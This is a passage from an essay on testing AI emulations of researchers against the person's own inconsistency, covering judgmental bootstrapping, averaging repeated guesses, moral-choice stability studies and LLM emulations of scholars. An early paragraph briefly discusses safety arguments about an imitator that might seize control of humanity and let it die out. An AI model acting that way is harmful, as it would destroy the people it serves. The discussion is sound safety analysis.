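The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected under the post that the imitator might ask for help far too often. Suppose there are a thousand equally plausible models and only one is correct. If a different wrong model makes a different prediction from the rest on each decision, the imitator has to ask every time, about a thousand times in all. The number of questions can therefore grow in proportion to 1/p, where p is the correct model's initial probability, and Christiano thought p might be less than 2^(−10¹⁴). Cohen agreed about the worst case but called it "pretty preposterous" in practice, because ordinary observations would eliminate most of the wrong models much faster.

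Nobody has built a practical version for complex tasks. Cohen and colleagues (2024) called the exact method intractable and approximating it an open problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a related approach, in which an agent acts alone in situations similar to ones it has already asked about and otherwise consults a mentor. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would.

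Builders may not need a formal guarantee to avoid the worst outcomes. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator that took control of humanity and let it die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any human. Training that rewards accurate imitation pushes strongly against such behaviour. This is a good reason to think imitation is unlikely to cause human extinction, but it is less reassuring about bad research advice. Competent people sometimes give bad advice, so an emulation could give it somewhat more often and still be hard to tell apart from them.

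### Adding tests of the average and the distribution

A defender of the band can meet many of these objections by applying it only to single answers and requiring the emulation to pass two other tests. One would check its average difference from the person, as regulators do when they compare a generic drug with the brand-name one, and the other would compare the whole distribution of its answers with the person's.

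If the margin for the average is half a within-person standard deviation in either direction, an emulation with no systematic deviation must be tested on about 69 cases to have an 80 percent chance of passing. Most emulations like the one that always overestimates by 23 percent would fail the test.

The margin has to be narrower if one decision depends on many judgments. For a decision that averages *N* judgments, a reasonable margin is σ/√*N*, the noise in the person's own average. Checking that the emulation meets this margin takes about 17*N* test cases, or about 1,700 for the programme of 100 experiments. Averaging many runs of the emulation on each case would halve this number. The researcher would have to answer many more questions for the test than for the decision, which makes sense only if the emulation will make many such decisions.

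An average can also hide deviations that cancel out. An emulation might be half a standard deviation too optimistic about one kind of experiment and equally pessimistic about another. Testing about 63 cases of each kind separately would reveal this, but only if the builders know which kinds to separate. Otherwise, they would have to detect that the differences vary slightly more than they should, which takes about 1,100 cases even if they know the person's noise exactly.

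Comparing whole distributions can show that an emulation is too steady, is too erratic or gives too many middling answers. (Builders of a fixed-answer emulation should allow for the noise it leaves out.) But this comparison is of little use for rare answers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common method, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A gap of one percentage point becomes statistically significant only with about 37,000 answers each from the emulation and the person.

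The added tests therefore let the band catch common, consistent errors, but they take a lot of the researcher's time. They don't make the copies any more independent, so all the copies will still share any deviation too small to detect. For rare and dangerous answers, it makes more sense to decide in advance which kinds are unacceptable and have someone check for them before anyone acts on the emulation's advice. That rule would not depend on how inconsistent the researcher is, because such an answer would be unacceptable from the researcher too.

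## Whether an emulation should copy a person's noise or remove it

Occasion noise adds to the error of a researcher's answers, which is a reason to leave it out of an emulation. Psychologists found decades ago that even a crude copy of a judge can be more accurate than the judge, apparently because the copy leaves out the noise. But some work benefits from variation, and smoothing out a person's answers can remove knowledge along with the noise.

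### Formulas that beat the judges they copy

Judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical technique called bootstrapping, replaces a person with a simple model of that person's decisions. An investigator records the person's judgments of many cases, along with the facts the person had, and finds the weighted sum of those facts that best reproduces the judgments. The investigator doesn't use the right answers to fit the model. The formulas for the hail forecasters were models of this kind.

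Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether such a formula could be more accurate than the person it modeled. He used judgments that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using only the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly either psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, then correlated both the ratings and the formula's predictions with the diagnoses.

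| | Correlation of ratings with diagnoses | Correlation of formula with diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| All 29 psychologists' ratings averaged | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72 percent of the formulas were still more accurate than the psychologist. The gains were small, but there was little room for improvement, because even the best weighted sum of the scores, fitted to the diagnoses themselves, reached only 0.46.

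Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and distraction change how a psychologist weighs the same scores from one profile to the next, whereas the formula applies the psychologist's usual weights every time. The formula still keeps the psychologist's biases, such as a habit of relying too much on one score.

Later research found the same pattern in many other tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgment tasks (249 in the version published in 2008) in 78 papers. People's judgments had an average correlation of 0.55 with the right answers, and formulas fitted to those judgments averaged 0.64. The 0.64 may be somewhat too high, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated it from published statistics and did not test the formulas on new cases.

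The formulas' advantage averaged 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. The expert figure is more relevant because anyone worth emulating as a researcher is an expert.

### Averaging one person's guesses

A more direct way to remove some of the noise is to ask the person again and average the answers. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance, in *Measuring the crowd within again*. The table shows the mean squared errors from both studies.

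| Study and timing | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Improvement on first guess (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 555 | 638 | 508 | 8 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 18 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 589 | 615 | 541 | 8 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 10 |

The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess every time, even though the second guess was always worse than the first. The evidence that waiting helps is mixed. The delay significantly increased the average's advantage over only the first guess in the original study, and over only the second in the replication.

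A delay between guesses should make averaging them more effective if people partly remember their earlier answers, since remembered answers repeat the same error. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, studied almost 1.2 million guesses by visitors to Dutch casinos, who competed for €100,000 by estimating how many objects were in a container. Averaging a visitor's first two guesses reduced the squared error by 16 to 18 percent when they were made at the same time, and by about 30 percent when they were made more than five weeks apart. But visitors chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from the others.

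In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026), people judged three times whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Combining three of a person's answers helped more than combining two, but spreading them over three weeks didn't help further, perhaps because people remember little about their answers to 80 pairs of strangers' faces even within one session. Copies of an emulation can start with no memory of one another's answers, so their builders would not need to wait between runs.

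Averaging cannot correct a mistake that the person makes every time. In the casino competitions, the average of many guesses from one visitor was barely better than the average of two guesses from different visitors. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that the variance of visitors' lasting personal biases was about twice that of their noise. A perfect fixed-answer emulation, which always gives the person's central answer, removes the noise as endless averaging would, but keeps all of these biases.

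People can sometimes improve an estimate by averaging it with a second one that they reach by deliberately thinking differently. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked 101 students to estimate the dates of 40 historical events twice. Some students simply made a second estimate, and averaging it with the first reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points. Others had to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a new estimate. Averaging their two estimates reduced the error by 4.1 points, compared with 7.1 points for averaging with another student's estimate.

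White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, argue that the benefit of the special instructions disappears under other measures of accuracy. They don't dispute that averaging helps. In their reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list that paper among eight that found a benefit from averaging one person's estimates.

### Knowledge that a simple model leaves out

A bootstrapping formula lumps together noise and anything else in a person's judgments that it can't express. Suppose a formula predicts a researcher's ratings of proposals from the sample size, the cost and the clarity of the hypothesis. Once in a hundred proposals, the researcher notices that the test data overlap with the training data and rejects an otherwise attractive plan. The formula has no term for this flaw, so the rejection looks like a lapse. A retest would show that it wasn't, because the researcher would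 reject the proposal again.

Goldberg's data show that the psychologists had some knowledge of this kind. He used an equation that splits the formula's advantage over the judge into a gain and a loss:

advantage = *G* × *R*ₑ × (1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the weighted sum of scores that best predicts them (0.46).
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the formula fitted to them (0.77 on average).
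- *G* is the correlation between those two weighted sums (0.68).
- *C* is the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and the ratings that the weighted sums leave unexplained (0.08).

The gain from applying the weights consistently is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.072. The loss is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046, which leaves a net gain of about 0.03. If the unexplained part of the ratings had been pure noise, both *C* and the loss would have been close to zero. The formulas therefore discarded some real insight, but they were more accurate overall because they discarded more noise.

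The last row of the earlier table supports this reading. Averaging the ratings of 29 psychologists had already cancelled most of their individual noise, so fitting a formula to the average could remove little more. The formula still lost the psychologists' insight, and its correlation with the diagnoses was 0.33, compared with 0.35 for the average itself.

A perfect fixed-answer emulation would avoid this loss because a person's central answers include any reaction to an unusual case that the person would have again. For example, if the psychologists' reliability was 0.70, removing only the noise would have raised their average correlation from 0.28 to 0.28/√0.70, or 0.33, which is higher than the formulas' 0.31. But real emulations learn from a limited number of answers, and a reaction that appears only once or twice in the record is hard to tell from a slip.

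Experts may have more of this knowledge to lose. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, *C* averaged 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices, which would explain why formulas barely outperformed the experts. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since such knowledge is of little use in many laboratory experiments. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), which excluded studies where people received feedback or could learn during the task, found that formulas generally beat people but found no clear evidence that the advantage depends on expertise.

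People did beat their formulas in some of the studies that Kaufmann and Wittmann list. Managers predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed beat theirs by 0.08. Clinicians estimating patients' IQ from an inkblot test beat theirs by 0.14 or more, but students doing the same task beat theirs by 0.19, so expertise was probably not the reason. The inkblot study had only 30 patients with ten scores each, which is very little data for fitting a formula.

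### Answers that have no average

Forecasts of 40 and 60 percent can be averaged, but two proofs can't. Choosing the most frequent answer doesn't work if ten attempts produce ten different ideas. For open-ended work like this, it is unclear what a researcher's central answer would be.

An emulation that varies can also find things that a typical attempt misses. Suppose a researcher reading a proof would notice a subtle gap in it on 20 percent of days. A fixed-answer emulation, which always gives the researcher's most frequent verdict, would approve the proof every time. A sampling emulation, which varies as the researcher would, has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent chance of finding the gap at least once in ten independent readings.

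This works because a gap is easier to check than to find. Someone would still have to examine every reported gap, including false ones. If the researcher would wrongly report a gap in a sound proof on 5 percent of days, ten readings would produce at least one false report 40 percent of the time. Without a reliable way to check the reports, the extra readings could do more harm than good.

Even when variety is useful, occasion noise is a limited source of it. The researcher has the same training and blind spots every day, and the casino guesses show how little variety one person may provide. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) says that variation in people's decisions can carry valuable information about their background knowledge, moral views and life experiences. Most of those differences are between people and would remain if each person were perfectly consistent. A laboratory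 that wants varied ideas might therefore gain more by emulating several researchers, as long as the emulations don't all make the same errors. It could also ask one emulation to assume its first idea is wrong and propose another.

The spread of a person's estimates can be useful in itself. Suppose a researcher's central estimate for a project is ten weeks. Someone planning the project would want to know whether the researcher would say between nine and eleven weeks on another day, or anything from four to twenty-five. A single draw from a sampling emulation doesn't show this. The user would have to run it many times, or the builders could have the emulation report both the central estimate and the spread. The spread still wouldn't show how accurate the estimate is, because a researcher can be consistently too optimistic.

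### One decision and ten attempts

Suppose a researcher would pursue approach A to a problem on 70 percent of days and approach B on the other 30 percent. An emulation could always choose A, choose between them at random with those probabilities, or report the 70/30 split.

The best choice depends on how likely the approaches are to work. The table gives the chance of at least one success if A has a 40 percent chance of being workable and B independently has a 20 percent chance. Every attempt is assumed to succeed if the approach is workable and fail otherwise.

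| Emulation's behaviour | One attempt (percent) | Ten parallel attempts (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 40 | 40 |
| A 70/30 draw for each attempt | 34 | 52 |
| Report both, and the user decides | 40, if the user chooses A | 52, if the user tries both |

For a single attempt, the draw loses some of the advantage of A and gains nothing. It would beat "always A" only if the researcher usually preferred the worse approach. With the two chances reversed, always choosing A would succeed 20 percent of the time and the draw 26 percent. But a user who knew that the researcher was usually wrong would do even better by choosing B.

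An emulation that always chooses A will fail in all ten attempts if A is unworkable. One that draws its choice at random each time has a 97 percent chance of trying B at least once in ten attempts. If the emulation instead reports both approaches, the user can assign some attempts to each, as the head of a research group would, without leaving it to chance. The user can also take account of facts the emulation lacks, such as whether the laboratory has the equipment for B.

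Variety helps in this example because attempts at the same approach are assumed to succeed or fail together. If each attempt instead had an independent 40 or 20 percent chance of success, ten attempts at A would produce at least one success 99.4 percent of the time, and ten draws would do so 98.4 percent of the time. Real research problems are probably somewhere in between, because an approach may be hopeless whoever tries it, but a workable one can also fail if someone carries it out badly.

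The 70 and 30 percent are how often the researcher would choose each approach, not how likely each is to work. Like the pathologist's verdicts on tumours near a cut-off, they also don't show whether the researcher is erratic or considers the two approaches about equally good. A useful report would therefore also give how far apart the researcher usually rates them.

### Which emulation suits which use

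A fixed-answer emulation is better when someone will act on a single estimate, forecast or verdict, and fairer when people expect equal treatment. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite Kahneman and his co-authors' argument that organizations such as credit-rating and insurance agencies should treat identical cases alike. Two authors who submit equally good papers would have a similar complaint if an emulated reviewer accepted one and rejected the other by chance.

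A sampling emulation is better for searching for ideas or flaws when someone can check what it finds. It is also necessary for studying how a procedure would work with the real person involved. Suppose a funder wants to know how often a panel of three researchers would reverse its decision on a second review. Emulations that always give the same answer would never reverse a decision, so the panel would look more reliable than it is.

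Users of an accurate sampling emulation can get nearly the same result as a fixed-answer one by running it many times and taking the average or the most frequent answer, but they cannot recover the spread of the person's answers from a fixed-answer emulation. This is a reason to build the sampling version when both kinds of use are likely, although each such average or most frequent answer would require many runs.

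The sampling version is harder to build, however, because current simulations give much more consistent answers than the people they represent, and making them vary on the right questions requires many repeated answers from the person. Without those answers, builders would do better to aim for the person's central answer and say they don't know how much the person would vary around it. When they want variety, they can explicitly ask the simulation for different approaches.

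## Applying the band to research problems the person never faced

A tolerance band comes from repeated answers to the same case, but research problems rarely allow fair repeats, because a researcher who has spent a month on a problem brings what they learned to the second attempt. People would also most want an emulation for new problems, which the researcher has never answered. Anyone who uses the band for these problems has to decide which changes of answer count as noise, and then apply a figure measured on familiar cases to unfamiliar ones.

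### Who should get the kidney

Two studies of a moral choice tried to separate noise from real change. In both, people chose which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people to make these choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, who differed in details such as how long they had waited and how many years of life they would gain. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled to make the pairs hard to recognise. Three of the six were meant to be easy and three to divide opinion. The results cover 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another.

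Participants departed from their own usual choice at most 1 percent of the time on the clear pairs. For controversial pairs, the paper's summary reports 10 to 18 percent, while the averages for individual pairs in its tables run from 10 to 14 percent. These rates are not directly comparable with retest agreement, because two answers differ when exactly one of them departs from the usual choice. Judging by the averages and spreads in the larger experiment, two answers from the same person to a controversial pair would differ about a fifth of the time.

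Close calls help explain the changes. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail, and from that how nearly equal the two patients were in that person's eyes. On controversial pairs, choices were more stable when the gap between the patients was wider, with a correlation of 0.43. Haste does not seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones.

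In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with eight details per patient. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, typically about two days apart. Participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

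The participants in both studies were members of the public with nothing at stake, and both papers warn that doctors might answer differently. The participants also had little reason to learn about kidney allocation between sessions, whereas a researcher's field keeps changing.

### Changed answers and changed rules

Suppose someone chooses patient A in seven sessions out of ten and patient B in the other three. The person is probably wavering if the three Bs are scattered among the As, but has probably changed their mind if all three come at the end. There are 120 possible orders, so noise alone would put all the Bs last less than 1 percent of the time. The stability figures above would be 70 percent either way, because they don't depend on the order. With answers from only two sessions, nobody can tell wavering from a change of mind.

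Keswani and colleagues looked for changes of mind in another way. They fitted a formula to each person's 60 choices in a session, fitted another to the next session, and checked how often the formulas predicted the same choice on new pairs. The idea is that someone can give varying answers while applying a stable rule, or can change the rule itself. Splitting the participants at the median on both measures gave these groups:

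| | Formulas stable across sessions | Formulas unstable across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to repeated pairs stable | 147 people | 49 people |
| Answers to repeated pairs unstable | 55 people | 153 people |

Sixty noisy choices determine a formula only roughly, so a person's formulas will differ between sessions even if the rule never changes. Boerstler and colleagues measured part of this effect by simulating people who applied one fixed rule. In their larger experiment, formulas fitted to different sessions of the same simulated person agreed on 88.6 percent of pairs. The figure was 79.6 percent for different sessions of the same real person and 73.4 percent for two different people.

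Boerstler and colleagues take the 9-point gap between real and simulated people as evidence that participants changed their rules. But the simulated people had no noise, and someone with a fixed rule and ordinary occasion noise would also score below 88.6 percent. The comparison does not show how far below. A fairer benchmark would be simulated people who keep one rule but apply it as inconsistently as the participants did.

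Some of the evidence in the larger study has the same weakness. People with unstable answers tended to have unstable formulas (correlation 0.65), as one would expect if noise in the answers caused both. Keswani and colleagues also report that people who were unstable on both measures increasingly shifted their weights as the sessions went on, but their measure of this shift sums the squared changes between consecutive sessions, so it can only grow.

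Two other findings are harder to attribute to noise. Agreement between a person's formulas fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was only −0.12. If noise were the only cause, sessions a week apart would agree as well as sessions two days apart. People with stable answers also relied increasingly on the factor they already considered most important, and noise would not shift them all in the same direction. So some rules probably changed within two weeks, but less than the raw disagreement between formulas suggests.

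The effect of time offers a way to keep real change out of a tolerance band. If a person's central answer drifts, and the drift is unrelated to the noise, then

mean squared difference after a gap = 2σ² + mean squared change in the central answer

where σ is the within-person standard deviation. Suppose a researcher estimates the chances that various experiments will work. Repeated estimates have a mean squared difference of 210 after one week and 240 after four. If drift adds the same amount each week, it adds 10, which leaves 200 for a gap of zero and gives σ = √(200/2) = 10 percentage points. An investigator who had only retests after 26 weeks would find a mean squared difference of 460 and put σ at about 15. The resulting band would be half as wide again as the researcher's noise justifies.

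Fading memory can produce the same pattern, because people repeat more of their old answers after a week than after a month. It probably doesn't explain the drift between kidney formulas, since most of the pairs in each session were new, but it would be a serious problem with memorable research questions.

### Four reasons for a different answer

Suppose a researcher estimates in March that a training method has a 30 percent chance of failing, reads a paper in April that reports a failure, and raises the estimate to 60 percent in May. The change comes from new information, so the two estimates should not widen the band. The emulation's builders could still use them as a test by asking it for one answer without the paper and another with it, then comparing the shift with the researcher's. One such comparison would prove little, because noise affects both of the researcher's estimates.

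A change of verdict after longer thought is harder to classify. A researcher might approve a proof after ten minutes and find a gap in it after a week, with no new information from anyone else. A strict reading of the definition would count this as noise, but once the researcher has found the gap, they will report it every time. It makes more sense to treat the ten-minute and one-week verdicts as answers to different questions, each with its own central answer and its own noise. The one-week verdict still depends partly on luck, since the researcher could have spent that week looking in the wrong place. An emulation test therefore needs to fix how long the person has to think, and builders should not use a band measured on quick answers to judge slow ones.

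Fatigue belongs in the band because it is temporary. But if the first test is always in the morning and the second in the evening, fatigue may shift all the answers in the same direction and look like a change of mind. Retesting the person after a rest would distinguish the two. A similar ambiguity arises in Keswani and colleagues' study, where some participants came to rely on fewer factors. They may have been saving effort, in which case an AI system should ignore the change, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case it should adopt the change. The sessions lasted about 22 minutes and were roughly two days apart, so tiredness would have worn off, but boredom with the task might not have.

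A person may also have no preference. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who considers two patients equally deserving can choose a different one each time without being inconsistent in their views. Both kidney studies made participants pick one patient, so indifference and difficulty look the same in the results. Investigators could tell them apart by slightly improving one option. An indifferent person should then choose the improved option every time, while someone torn between competing considerations would probably still waver. If a researcher really is indifferent between two experiments, an emulation that picks either one has made no mistake, though reporting a tie would be better. Indifference is not always harmless, because, as Boerstler and colleagues note, the patients care which of them gets the kidney.

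Someone has to decide which of these reasons applies to each changed answer, and an emulation's builders gain from calling every change noise. They could ask the researcher for the reason before anyone reveals the emulation's answer. Such explanations help most when they name something checkable, such as a paper, and are less reliable about the person's own reasoning. In the kidney study, even people with stable answers said they used more factors than their choices reflected.

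### Carrying the band over to harder problems

Fingerprint examiners waver more on comparisons they find difficult, and the kidney results show that the effect can be large. A perfect sampling emulation would disagree with a participant's recorded choice on less than 2 percent of the clear pairs and about 20 percent of the controversial ones. Investigators who measured the person's noise only on clear pairs would wrongly reject this emulation when they tested it on controversial ones. Builders would make the same mistake if they measured a researcher's noise on routine questions and then tested the emulation on new problems.

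One remedy is to predict how noisy the researcher's judgments would be on a new problem. The kidney studies suggest a way to do this, because the gap between how much a person favors each of two patients can be calculated even for a pair the person has never seen. But the correlation between that gap and stability is 0.43, which leaves more than 80 percent of the variation in stability unexplained. New kidney patients also differ in the same few details as the old ones, whereas a new research problem may involve considerations that never came up before. Investigators could test the method on problems the researcher has judged more than once, by predicting the noise on the hardest ones from the rest.

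Estimating the band by running a sampling emulation many times on the new problem would be easier, but the band's width would then depend on the emulation being tested, so a more erratic emulation would get a wider band.

Even an accurately predicted band can be too wide to test an emulation. Suppose a researcher's repeated estimates of the same experiment's chance of success have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for routine experiments and 20 for very unfamiliar ones. For a sampling emulation, the band is 14 points either way on a routine experiment and 55 on an unfamiliar one. If the researcher's recorded estimate for an unfamiliar experiment is 50 percent, any answer from 0 to 100 percent passes. Unfamiliar experiments are also the ones on which the emulation's users have the least other guidance.

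One response is to cap the band, as European drug regulators stop widening their limits once variability within a patient reaches 50 percent. If the band were capped at twice its routine width, or about 28 points either way, a perfect sampling emulation would fall outside it 33 percent of the time on unfamiliar experiments, and a perfect fixed-answer emulation 17 percent. The cap would therefore reject systems that faithfully emulate a person who is unsure.

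The regulators' cap avoids this because it applies to an average difference, which a larger study can measure more precisely. A cap on an emulation's systematic deviation would work the same way. Its builders could require the emulation's estimates to be no more than 10 points too high or too low on average, however noisy the researcher is. Noisier questions would need more testing. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point deviation, the builders would need about 4 cases when the standard deviation is 5 points and about 63 when it is 20.

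A cap is reasonable for a class of hard problems but not for a single answer. When the band for a new problem covers nearly every possible answer, comparing the emulation with the researcher provides almost no information. Anyone who wants to rely on the emulation's answer then has to check the reasons it gives or run the experiment.

### Emulations of philosophers and scientists

Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, made an early attempt to emulate a named scholar on new questions. They trained GPT-3 further on Daniel Dennett's works, then asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. They collected four of the model's answers to each question, without selecting the best, and asked 425 people to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

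Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer from the machine's 51 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 20 percent, and the researchers had predicted 80. If the experts either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random, they recognised it about 39 percent of the time. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants scored close to chance.

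The test measured whether people could tell the model's answers from Dennett's, not whether the model's answers matched his views. An expert might reject a clumsily phrased answer that Dennett would have agreed with, or accept a fluent one that he would have disowned. Dennett also answered each question only once. He later wished he had added a sentence to his answer about robots, so a second answer might have differed. If he had answered twice, the experts could have judged some of his second answers alongside the model's, which would have shown how often they fail to recognize a genuine answer. Dennett died in 2024, so nobody can collect second answers from him now.

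*MirrorMind* (2025) introduced a test based on 200 scientists, in which a model receives a scientist's recent papers and has to pick the next one from ten candidates. A scientist's next paper depends on funding and collaborators as well as judgment, so even a perfect copy of the scientist might not always pick it. The scientist can't provide a retest either, because they have already written the paper.

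Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tested unfamiliar problems more directly. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers and held back each one's most recent topic. They then gave models the papers on earlier topics and asked how the researcher would motivate and approach work on the new one. Three senior PhD students rated 100 outputs from each of two models. They judged that GPT-5.1 had carried over the researcher's way of thinking in 2 percent of its outputs, and a version of Qwen 3 in none. Most of the other outputs imitated the researcher's earlier methods or tried and failed to go beyond them. Giving the models other papers on the new topic raised the figures only to 4 and 1 percent.

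Without a human benchmark, it is hard to tell whether these percentages are as bad as they look. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, and nobody knows how they would have rated the researcher's own second attempt. A comparison with generic answers is more informative. Another model scored how closely each output matched the real paper, from 1 to 5. GPT-5.1 scored 3.64 when given no earlier papers, 3.62 with the right researcher's papers and 3.49 with another researcher's. By this measure, it did better with the right papers than the wrong ones because the wrong ones made its answers worse, not because it benefited from knowing the researcher. The other three models in the main comparison also did slightly better without the researcher's earlier work.

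Researchers' ratings of ideas are easier to predict. In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas on a five-point scale, and the team trained a separate model on each researcher's ratings. The team then tested the models on ideas for 80 research requests the models had not seen.

| Whose preferences | Pairs ordered correctly by that person's model (percent) | Pairs ordered correctly by the other person's model (percent) |
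|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| Researcher 2 | 80.0 | 74.6 |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so most of what the models learned was common to both people. What they learned about the individual added 2 percentage points for one researcher and 5 for the other. The team also used the models to train systems that generate ideas to each person's taste. One researcher preferred these ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons and the other in 17 of 30, results that would not be unusual if they had no preference.

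A retest would show how much the model could still improve. If researcher 1 would order only 80 percent of pairs the same way again, a perfect fixed-answer emulation would score roughly between 80 and 89 percent, and the model's 76.6 percent would be close to that. If the researcher would order 95 percent the same way, the model would be at least 18 points short.

Noise matters even more when a system learns from very few answers. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) modeled the taste of seven researchers in quantum algorithms, using 15 choices that each researcher made between pairs of proposals. Their system starts from preferences typical of the field and adjusts them to the individual. They report that the seven researchers' tastes differed sharply, and that researchers sometimes chose opposite proposals from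 the same pair when each proposal was better on some criteria.

The kidney participants contradicted themselves most on pairs like those. If the quantum researchers were equally inconsistent, about two of each person's 15 choices would depart from their usual preference, and the system might treat those choices as part of that person's taste. Two researchers could also make opposite choices on a pair because both were undecided. Asking each of them about the disputed pairs again would show whether they disagreed because of a lasting difference in taste or by chance.

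### Ways to retest a researcher

Ratings of proposals are the easiest place to start, because repeats are hard to notice among many other items. Someone who is already rating 2,000 ideas could rate 100 of them again for 5 percent more work. If the differences were roughly normal, 100 repeats would place the within-person standard deviation between about 12 percent below the estimate and 16 percent above it. A scale with more than five points would capture smaller changes. Repeating some ideas after a week and others after two months would help separate noise from drift. The method would also suit collections of expert choices such as TASTE, which Fan and colleagues describe as a benchmark of experts' preferences between AI safety proposals.

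Predictions of experimental results can eventually be checked. A researcher could estimate the chances of success for a batch of other people's unfinished experiments, then estimate them again a few weeks later, before any results are out. Once the results arrive, the investigators could compare the emulation's estimates with the researcher's, the researcher's two sets of estimates with each other, and all of them with the results. An emulation that differs from the researcher but predicts the results better may be leaving out the researcher's noise, or it may be drawing on knowledge the researcher lacks.

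Choosing the next experiment is closer to what people would want from an emulated researcher. *TasteVal* (2026) measures the experimental taste of AI systems against that of human experts. To test an emulation of one person, investigators could cut off the record of someone else's project at a point where the team had to make a decision, and ask what to do next. The researcher's own past projects would not work, because the researcher knows how they turned out.

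If the researcher describes an experiment freely instead of choosing from a list, judges have to decide whether two descriptions amount to the same experiment. They could compare pairs of proposals without knowing whether both came from the researcher or one came from the emulation. Subtracting the rate of disagreement for the researcher's own pairs from the rate for mixed pairs would give the excess disagreement used earlier for accept-or-reject verdicts. The judges' errors would make both rates less accurate, but wouldn't favor either source.

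None of this works for a problem that takes a month, because nobody forgets a month's work. The investigators would need a matched problem, which poses a similar difficulty in a different setting. As with similar cases in court records, the person may have good reasons to answer the two problems differently, so

mean squared difference between matched problems = 2σ² + mean squared difference between their central answers

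Matched problems therefore overstate the noise unless someone can estimate the last term. Short problems offer one way to do this, because a researcher can be given either the same problem again or a matched one. Suppose the mean squared difference between the researcher's two estimates is 200 when a short problem is repeated exactly and 350 when a matched one replaces it. Imperfect matching accounts for the extra 150. If the figure for matched long problems is 600, subtracting 150 leaves 450, so σ is 15 percentage points instead of the uncorrected 17. This assumes that the long problems are as well matched as the short ones, which would be hard to check.

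Practice also complicates the comparison, because a researcher who has solved one problem may see the answer to its match at once. Randomising the order would keep practice from favouring either problem, and a consistent difference between first and second attempts would show how much practice helps, but the second attempt would still not be independent of the first. Some problems are worth a month's work because nobody has seen anything like them, so they have no match. Investigators can't measure the researcher's noise directly on those problems, and any band they use is a guess based on other problems.
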